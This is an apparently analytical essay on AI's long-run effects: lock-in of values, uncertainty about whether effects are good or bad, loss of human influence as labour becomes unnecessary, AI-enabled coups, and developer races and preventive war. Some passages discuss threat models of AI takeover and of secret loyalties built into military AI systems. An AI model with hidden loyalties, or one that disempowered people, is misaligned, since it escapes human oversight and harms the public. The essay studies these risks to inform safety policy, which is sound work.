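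Suppose one state, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it, along with control over the army and police, or at least over the machines that do their work. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single accident can destroy them all, and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted. Human institutions have never been able to do this, because founders die and their successors interpret them freely. Two rival states could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

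MacAskill adds other ways that power could become entrenched. Rulers might stop dying of old age, or design a population that agrees with them. Inventions might stop upsetting the balance of power because little was left to invent. And if a star system turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled it first could keep it.

A regime also wouldn't need all this at the start. It might secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it undermines the v/r calculation, which assumes that r stays constant. If a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has a 35% chance of getting through ten periods, or more than ten thousand years. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting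 that long would be practically zero.

MacAskill guesses that the range of values the future might have will narrow by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than extinction or an AI takeover. He gives little evidence for this large claim. Karnofsky also relied on lock-in, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists it among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in through AGI would require developers to solve alignment well enough that a system keeps its goals for centuries, and rivals would have to be unable to interfere. MacAskill says he isn't confident that such events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter.

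If lock-in happens, the indirect effects of AI could matter most in the years just before it. Polarisation that would have faded in twenty years might influence a constitution that somebody makes permanent in year ten.

Many people who think that all other effects eventually fade make an exception for extinction, because it is irreversible. MacAskill qualifies this exception. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. Treating both chances as 50% leaves a 25% chance that this part of the universe stays empty, so preventing human extinction does about 75% less to ensure that there is some civilisation here than it first appears. Neither possibility makes preventing extinction less important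 for ensuring that there are people, so for anyone asking about human survival, extinction remains the one effect with an r of zero.

An AI takeover raises a similar problem. AI systems that disempowered or killed people would probably build their own civilisation afterwards. Anyone who thinks it is impossible to judge whether one future civilisation would be better than another therefore can't call the takeover bad for the long-run future. They can still object that people would lose their power or their lives, which requires no forecast of the next million years.

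### When nobody knows the sign

Knowing that lock-in will make an effect last is not enough to know whether the effect is good. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued from this kind of ignorance against consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) summarizes his objection as the claim that we are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of what we do. Even a trivial act can change when two people meet, and therefore which children they have. Those children will have descendants for as long as there are people, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

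The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, replied that much of this ignorance is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might, through some chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her could do so just as plausibly. These possibilities cancel out, leaving the foreseeable benefit to her. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

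In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect some large effects to be good and others to be bad, and no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves considers this a real problem, particularly for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. The line between the two may not be sharp, but the indirect effects of AI clearly fall on the complex side, because people have specific arguments for both directions.

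Brian Tomasik illustrates this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) by arguing with his younger self about seat belts. Seat belts save lives, but the people they save will eat many chickens and fish, which he considers bad enough to reverse the verdict. Safer cars may also lead to more driving and more parking lots, so that fewer wild animals live short and painful lives on that land, which reverses the verdict again. More driving also warms the climate and may destabilise international politics. At each step the younger Tomasik assumes that everything he hasn't yet considered cancels out, so his answer depends entirely on where he stops.

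Forecasters have a poor record even over much shorter periods. The political scientist Philip Tetlock wrote that his experts' accuracy had declined towards chance at five years, although Tarsney notes that it was still well above chance. Hardly anyone has tested forecasts that look more than a century ahead. This is a serious problem for claims about the year 3000, but somewhat less serious for claims about dangers AI might bring within a few decades.

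All of Tarsney's calculations use exact probabilities. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen drops this assumption, and in 2021 he made a stronger claim than Greaves. If our evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities, we may have only a range of them, and then an act's expected value is also a range. Suppose it runs from −10 to +10. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 shifts it to between −9 and +11, so we still can't tell whether the act is worth doing. If the expected value had been exactly 0, the same benefit would have settled the question. Mogensen argues that this kind of cluelessness can affect even comparisons that seem easy, such as whether a highly effective charity does more good than an ordinary one.

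### A popular chatbot

Suppose a company releases a chatbot and hundreds of millions of people start using it. Many of them take AI seriously for the first time, so voters ask about its dangers, governments hire experts, and more students go into safety research. Investors notice too and put large sums into the company's rivals, and every developer speeds up its schedule.

Write a for the fraction by which the attention reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, and b for the fraction by which the race increases it. If the risk was 10% before the release, it becomes

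10% × (1 − a)(1 + b)

If a and b are both 10%, the final risk is 9.9%, and the release has made people very slightly safer. If a is 9% instead, the final risk is 10.01%, and the release has done harm. Nobody can estimate either number to within a percentage point. If each could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the final risk could be anywhere from about 8.2% to about 11.8%. The release might be one of the best or worst things the company ever does, and we can't tell which by combining the two effects.

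Studying each effect separately may not help much, because the effects influence each other. Investors who hear warnings that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also learn that it is powerful, so attention to the risks can speed up the race to develop it. A reckless race can in turn frighten the public into demanding regulation. If another company would have released a similar chatbot six months later, the release mostly brought both effects forward by six months. That makes the net effect smaller, but it is still unclear whether it is positive or negative.

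Some evidence could narrow the ranges. Companies' investment plans from before the release would help show how much of the later investment the release attracted. Rivals' internal schedules would show whether they sped up. Repeated surveys would show how long the public stayed interested, which is the r of the attention effect, and budgets and statutes would show whether that interest led to safety work or rules with any force. Absolute numbers could be misleading. If spending on safety doubled while spending on more capable systems grew tenfold, a count of safety researchers alone would suggest an improvement.

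Rough evidence could be enough. If it showed that a was at least 10% and b at most 5%, the release would reduce the risk for all the remaining values of a and b. But estimating a and b from budgets and schedules also requires knowing how much risk a year of safety research removes and how much a hurried year adds. As Gan remarks, nobody has measured how productive safety research is. For now, someone who is confident that the chatbot helped or harmed human survival probably has a strong view about one of these two quantities.

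### Proxies, robust actions and targeted efforts

When a long-run effect can't be observed, one can try to measure a nearer-term proxy that tends to accompany it. Tomasik discusses a list of such proxies proposed by Shulman, which includes education, international peace, the quality of institutions, economic growth, population and technology. Tomasik thinks only some of these are fairly reliably good: peace and cooperation, better institutions, and the kinds of education that make people wiser. He is unsure about growth, and even less sure about technology, because it brings both dangers and the means of dealing with them sooner.

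Proxies make the chatbot problem more manageable, because one can at least ask whether the release made governments more or less willing to cooperate. But a proxy may stop tracking what matters once people try to change it directly. For example, treaties may be more common among peaceful countries without causing the peace. Shulman offered his list as candidates for discussion and acknowledged that the causal links between them are unclear. Technology is also on the list, so using the proxies to judge whether deploying AI is good assumes part of the answer.

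Tomasik advises favouring actions that help in many different scenarios. He imagines someone in 1800 who wants to do the most good for later centuries. That person knows almost nothing about modern economics, physics or computing, so they would surely pick the wrong specific problem. But they might correctly guess that peace, careful thought and good institutions would be worth promoting. Tomasik concludes that these causes are among the best options today, partly because promoting them leaves the hard questions to people who will know more.

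This is persuasive as a way of choosing what to fund, but it only helps someone who is free to choose among many actions. A company deciding whether to release its chatbot is considering a single action that isn't robustly good, and it can't choose a goal like world peace instead. It can look for a version of the release that keeps more of the good effect. For example, it could publish frank results from its safety tests, although these might also draw attention to how capable the system is.

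Tomasik also suggests treating the considerations one has already found as a sample of those still to come. In his example, Andrew scores five considerations about giving blood as 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. The average of 1 slightly favours donating, but the standard error is 2.6, so the next consideration could easily count against it. If later scores varied as much as these and were independent of one another, Andrew would need more than 130 considerations for an average of 1 to be two standard errors above zero. Magnus Vinding objected that a new insight can change a person's whole system of values, and therefore the scores of all earlier considerations.

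In a 2013 talk, Beckstead contrasted broad efforts, which make people generally better coordinated, more capable, better motivated or better informed, with targeted efforts, which address a particular danger. Tomasik quotes slides in which Beckstead says that broad approaches look more robustly good, that targeted ones may have outsized returns if done properly, and that it is "pretty unclear" where to aim between the two. Beckstead also concedes that broad efforts strengthen bad projects along with good ones. This is less of a problem for coordination and motives than for capability and information, and AI deployment mostly boosts capability and information.

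Karnofsky had a more practical objection to settling such questions by calculation. In the *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, he said he wouldn't feel comfortable dropping a promising and neglected cause because a rough estimate about the next few thousand years favoured another. He had seen cost-effectiveness estimates change a great deal when somebody looked into the details, so he wanted to do that first. The same caution would count against releasing or withholding a chatbot because of a calculation like the one above.

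The two doubts support different answers to Beckstead's question. Doubt about whether an effect is good or bad favours broad efforts, because it is easier to be confident that trust between governments is good than that a particular AI regulation is. Targeted efforts against extinction look better if the doubt is about whether effects last, because trust can vanish at the next election, while successfully preventing an extinction makes a difference for as long as people would otherwise have been gone. But a broad improvement has to last only as long as the danger does. If trust between two governments has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it lasts 20 years on average, which could be long enough if the most dangerous years of AI development come within the next two decades.

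## Do people keep influence when their labour is no longer needed?

The gradual scenario rests on the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work. If people owe their influence more to the vote, to what they own or to the trouble they can cause, they could keep much of it. There is only a little evidence on this, because no country has ever run without human labour. It comes from governments that have needed much less labour than others, and from groups that don't work at all.

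### How work turns into influence

Employers pay people because they need their work. Households spend most of that pay, so companies mostly produce what households will buy. In the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of output, and pay has been around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, the wages stop and companies produce for whoever still has money.

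(This link already has some slack in it. Households spend more than all workers together earn, so at least a seventh of their spending must come from profits, rents or borrowing.)

Work also gives people influence over the state, because the state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more inclusive and responsive. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had good reason to offer schooling and political rights. That reason weakens if taxes on AI companies fund the state and machines do its work.

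Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations look after people either because people bring in money or because people can affect who stays in power. Silicon Valley companies used to do their employees' laundry because they didn't want to lose them to a competitor. They think states build schools for much the same reason. They consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers, and reply that the demand may well survive, but governments will no longer have an economic reason to fund the schools.

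Some of the pressure to replace people comes from the law. An employer who hires a person must pay payroll taxes and follow rules on wages and safety, while few similar requirements apply to an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs that seem likely to be automated soon. Employers would then find fewer skilled applicants, which would give them another reason to automate.

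### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic and political influence shrinks, although they may live as comfortably as before or more so. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a rich economy.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
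|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or state payments, while more and more production serves AI operations | People can't afford necessities, and suppliers stop maintaining what they depend on |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and what the law is | Citizens live under rules they can't understand, in a state that treats human involvement as a security risk |

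Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival directly. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who have lost influence can't do much if the payments they live on stop. But somebody would have to stop the payments, and in a very rich economy they might cost too little for anyone to bother.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A government that wants to fire on protesters needs people willing to do it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen when machines can replace those people. A head of state might deploy AI systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Somebody at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the best AI to itself and use it for strategy, weapons design and hacking.

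Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty cooperate is only about 12%. If automation cuts the number of commanders to three, the chance that all of them cooperate rises to 73%. Real officers watch each other, so refusals tend to cluster and the difference would be smaller.

Machines could also refuse unlawful orders. If a developer trains a system to do so and the training works, every copy will refuse, which one can't expect of every soldier in an army. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI makes coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with one, but software permissions could also restrict an automated army more tightly than social norms restrict soldiers.

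Work by MacInnes and colleagues gives an ancient example of military need affecting ordinary people's standing. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. An automated army that only a few states could afford would be more like bronze, while cheap drones that anyone could buy might be more like iron.

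Tyranny could endanger human survival, though only indirectly. Nobody could overrule a ruler who took a reckless risk, and a regime with machine enforcers might become permanent.

### States that live from oil

Rentier states get their money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens, so their rulers need little from most of the population. These states are the closest available test of whether people keep political influence when their labour is no longer needed.

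The political scientist Michael Ross ran an influential version of this test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on exporting oil and minerals were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and some other differences, and that this was true beyond the Middle East. Ross suggested several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, so citizens make fewer demands. They can also pay for stronger security forces. Oil wealth may also fail to bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

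Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there, so someone comparing it with Denmark could wrongly attribute a much older difference to oil. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800, followed individual countries over time, and compared their paths with what might have happened without the resources. They found that increases in resource reliance were not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many of their tests were associated with slightly more democracy.

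Following the same country over time is the better way to isolate a cause, but a study that covers a long period could miss an effect that appeared only late in it. The rentier argument applies only when the ruler gets the money. For decades, foreign companies owned much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profit, and many governments took over the industry only in the 1970s.

Part of the disagreement may be about which countries oil affects. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway, which had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades when it found oil, is the usual example. On this evidence, oil helps autocrats stay in power more than it brings down established democracies. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because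 many of the rich countries likely to automate first are democracies.

Oil-rich autocracies also differ from one another. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when each came under a ruler who stayed in power for decades. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths per thousand births fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

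Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Because he didn't need his subjects' taxes, the comparison counts against the idea that labour is people's only leverage. But AI might remove the threat of revolt as well as the need for labour. Drago and Laine expect advanced surveillance to spot nearly every serious challenge and drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. They add that a ruler who bought people off could always go back to repression.

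Oil states are only a partial and mild test of what happens when labour is no longer needed. Even Saudi Arabia needs human doctors, soldiers and police officers, and Norway still taxes wages. Oil can also run out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30% from oil, Saudi Arabia gets 75% from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. They write that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' accounts start to look like these. But Norway and Congo have nearly the same share and treat their citizens very differently. The measure could show that a government has become less dependent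 on its people's work, but not how it will treat them as a result.

### Pensioners and other people without leverage at work

Pensioners are a more encouraging case. They have considerable political influence in most democracies, and politicians who propose cutting pensions usually face a backlash. This influence can't come directly from their labour. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and many own property. Younger people also have reason to support them, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

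However, this support depends on workers. American Social Security gets most of its money from payroll taxes, so it would need another source if wages shrank. A government that stopped paying pensions would also have to deal with nurses, police officers and soldiers whose parents had lost their income. If nobody worked, there would be no one to go on strike for the pensioners. Their position shows that a person can keep influence without working, but not that a whole population could.

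Being needed has not guaranteed people influence. Enslaved people did indispensable work and had no vote. In several Gulf states today, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, while citizens receive most of the state benefits. Labour gives people power only if they can withhold it, and that depends on the law and on who has the weapons. These cases weaken the claim that institutions keep serving people because they depend on their labour. But they also show that rulers can ignore people whose work they need, so it is hard to be confident that rulers will listen to people whose work they don't need.

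### Where the economy stands

Workers received 53.0% of American output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the second quarter was lower, at 52.9%, so statisticians have presumably revised it upwards. The 53.0% figure isn't comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use, which comes from a different series.

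AI can't have caused most of the decline in US workers' share of GDP. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) notes that the share has been falling for decades, partly because unions weakened and manufacturers moved well-paid jobs abroad.

The current figures resemble slow relative disempowerment. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1% and real hourly pay by 1.0%. If both kept rising at that pace for thirty years, workers would earn about a third more per hour, but their share of output would fall from 53% to roughly 38%. The estimate of their share is rough because the output and pay figures use different price indices.

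*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups.

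The same measure stood at 15% in July 2025. Employers have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where people use it to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, adds that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

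Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation of an earlier version flawed. Remote work has since become the main rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs AI can do are largely desk jobs that people can do from home, so either change could look responsible when studied alone. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work on early-career hiring remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The economist Joshua Mask also finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

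Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work doesn't naturally explain why the losses are concentrated where AI automates tasks. The gap also kept widening in the first half of 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. But employers may take years to adjust their hiring to remote work, so this timing doesn't rule out remote work as a cause. AI and remote work could both contribute, and these studies don't yet establish how much each does.

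Even if AI caused the whole gap, the economy would be far from the scenario. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% over the period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Governments still depend on taxes from work and on human staff, and young people who can't find a job can still vote. The more worrying possibility is that companies stop training beginners, which would leave fewer experienced workers in ten or fifteen years and give employers more reason to use machines instead.

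Healthy wages wouldn't rule out the scenario either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by work from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While some tasks still need a person, cheap machine work on the others can make that person more valuable. Near the end, too many people compete for the few tasks left, which drives wages down. Optimists and pessimists can therefore predict the same wages for years.

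### Shares, payments and votes

People who can't sell their labour could live on what they own. Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. At a 3% return, it could pay every Norwegian about $9,000 a year. A public fund that invested in AI companies could work the same way.

The pessimists disagree about how well owning capital would preserve people's influence. Drago and Laine expect people who have a lot of capital when AI arrives to keep their advantage permanently, because they will be able to buy as much superhuman labour as they want. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. For example, the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

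If Drago and Laine are right, giving everyone a stake early would be a very good remedy, but if Millidge is right, a public fund would have to keep buying into whatever companies came next. The aristocrats, however, lost relative influence, not their livelihoods. A greater danger is that people might become too weak to defend their property rights, a possibility Korinek and Stiglitz consider in work that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

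Governments could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. In a much richer economy they could easily afford it. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax on it would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. Paying for this would be harder in the years before that growth. Drago and Laine expect AI to take office jobs before capable robots bring very fast growth, so governments might have to support many more people on already tight budgets. A state that taxed its AI companies heavily might also fall behind one that didn't.

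They doubt that governments will choose to redistribute on this scale. They cite *The Great Leveler*, which attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But a government could keep everybody comfortable while inequality rose, so this history is more relevant to relative disempowerment than to survival. Redistribution would also make people depend on the state, so they would need some way to control it.

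That leaves the vote, which helps only if the people or machines with the weapons obey the winner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems in government follow the law rather than particular officials, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has sole access to the most capable systems. These measures seem more urgent than a basic income, because a government that no longer had to win elections could cancel the income. The evidence from oil-rich countries also suggests adopting them early, since the democracies that coped with oil had working institutions before the oil revenue arrived.

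Drago and Laine argue on their website that institutions alone won't be stable, so they want developers to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. That could work as long as a person with an AI system does better than the system alone. Once the person only slows the system down, somebody has to require or subsidise the human role. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to get around such rules when the rules cost them more, and regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

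### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from a democracy that raised most of its revenue from AI companies and needed few human workers, soldiers or officials. If its voters could still raise taxes on those companies and vote out governments the companies preferred, over several elections, dependence on labour would look much less important than Kulveit and colleagues think. No such country exists, and if one did and its voters lost their influence, they might not be able to regain it.

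Researchers can look for partial answers sooner. They could check whether the gap between what ordinary voters want and what legislatures pass is widest where labour's share of income has fallen furthest. They would have to address Haber and Menaldo's objection, because something else, such as the decline of unions, could reduce both workers' pay and their political influence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, to find out how much of the change in hiring AI causes. This comparison has a similar weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt AI.

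Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount those systems spend without supervision. It would be just as useful to measure how many people's cooperation a government needs to use force against its own citizens. If that number fell sharply while elections still changed policy, institutions would be protecting people more than the need for their labour does. If policy stopped following elections as the number fell, that would be much better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument than the oil states provide.

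## Does AI deployment make races and great-power war more likely?

A government that keeps human clerks and soldiers to preserve people's influence might fall behind one that automates both jobs. Fear of falling behind could also lead companies to neglect safety, and a state that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it can still win. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, which gives the great powers a strong reason not to fight one another.

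### A race between developers

A company that deploys a useful system earns money, which it can spend on computing power to train the next one. Its competitors then have to find money too or work faster, sometimes by cutting back on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the choice between speed and safety.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers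 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

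except that s can't go above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. The table also shows what happens when teams know more about each other, with μ still at 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
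| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see that the runner-up is close. AI companies are probably closest to the last column, because they publish test scores and customers can compare their products.

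When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 lowers that to 40%. The model leaves out revenue, but this result suggests that revenue could push the risk either way. If deployment mostly enriches the leader and widens its lead, the leader can be more careful. If the leader's success draws investors to the runner-up or new companies into the race, the race gets closer and more dangerous.

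Nobody has measured μ or e, so the percentages are only illustrations. If μ were 2, two uninformed teams would take every precaution even at maximum enmity. The model also assumes that there is a single finish line and that safety work always slows a team down. If Critch is right that customers want products that do what they ask, some safety work may pay for itself.

### Anthropic's pause clause

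There is some direct evidence that competition affects what companies promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the new policy, if Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

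The policy also commits Anthropic to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment covers the most dangerous case in the model, a close race in which at least one rival is careless, though Anthropic could still choose to delay in that case.

Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This could be true for each company separately, but if every company accepts the argument, none of them stops, just as both companies in the earlier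 example drop their human checks.

The change may be smaller than it looks. Someone who had pushed for it inside Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The new version also requires regular public reports on risk. A weaker promise doesn't prove that a company does less safety work, and Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training later in 2026. It has since revised the policy several more times, and version 3.4, from July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

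### Fighting before the balance shifts

States can respond to a rival's progress with force, even though war destroys part of whatever they are fighting over. Two states that agree on their chances of winning would both be better off dividing the prize in proportion to those chances. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains how such a deal can fail even when neither side is mistaken about anything. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

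Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. One state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 40% chance next year, because its rival is deploying AI faster. The winner takes everything except a fraction d, which the fighting destroys.

For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − d), or 6 − 6d. If it waits, the rival can give it the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. But from next year the rival could get 6 − 6d by fighting, so it won't accept less than that. This leaves at most 4 + 6d for the declining state, which is worth 3.6 + 5.4d today. The best offer the rival can be trusted to keep is therefore 4.6 + 5.4d, where 5.4d is the declining state's gain from avoiding the destruction. Fighting pays when

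6 − 6d > 4.6 + 5.4d

or when war destroys less than about 12% of the prize.

| Declining state's chance of winning next year | Best offer the rival can be trusted to keep | Fighting pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.95 + 4.05d | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.5 + 4.5d | 4.8% |
| 40% | 4.6 + 5.4d | 12% |
| 0% | 1 + 9d | 33% |

If the chance of winning falls only to 55%, the motive almost disappears, since hardly any war destroys so little. A slower decline also weakens the motive. If the chance falls from 60% to 40% in four yearly steps of five points, only the first step gives the declining state any reason to fight, and only if war destroys less than 0.5%. On this account, AI deployment is therefore most dangerous when a government expects it to change the military balance within a year or two.

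Some people expect that because they think whoever builds the most capable AI first will be unbeatable. The last row covers this extreme case, and even there fighting is worthwhile only if it destroys less than a third of the prize. A full nuclear war would destroy far more, so a nuclear-armed state would be tempted to fight only if it thought the fighting would stay limited, for example to sabotage of a rival's data centres, or if it thought it could escape retaliation.

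Powell himself raised doubts about the mechanism in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, noting that it seems to need a very large shift in power, and that states can offset part of a shift by spending more on weapons and less on other things. Debs and Monteiro go further, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. They argue that if everyone can see a state's military investments, the threat of attack deters it from making them, so war requires uncertainty about what the rising state is doing.

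AI fits this account only partly. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show how good its models are. Open deployment reduces that uncertainty because foreign governments can test what a company sells, but in the race model this openness also makes developers less careful. Threats may also deter AI investment less well than they deter a weapons programme, since a government that gave up AI would lose the economic benefits too.

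A rising state could also reassure its rival by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power* that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes to avoid a war. To do the same with AI, a state would need to prove that it wasn't secretly training a more capable system, which would be harder than proving that a strip of land was demilitarised.

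### Retaliation and time to decide

Nuclear weapons limit preventive war because the attacked state can retaliate, and AI might threaten that ability. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, held in 2017 with nuclear and AI specialists. Looking ahead to 2040, the participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken nuclear stability, but they disagreed about how.

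Much of the discussion concerned the submarine problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the rival finds all ten only 35% of the time. It would have to find each with 99% probability to get all ten nine times out of ten, and a single survivor could still destroy many cities. (One breakthrough in sensors might reveal all the submarines together, in which case the calculation is too reassuring.)

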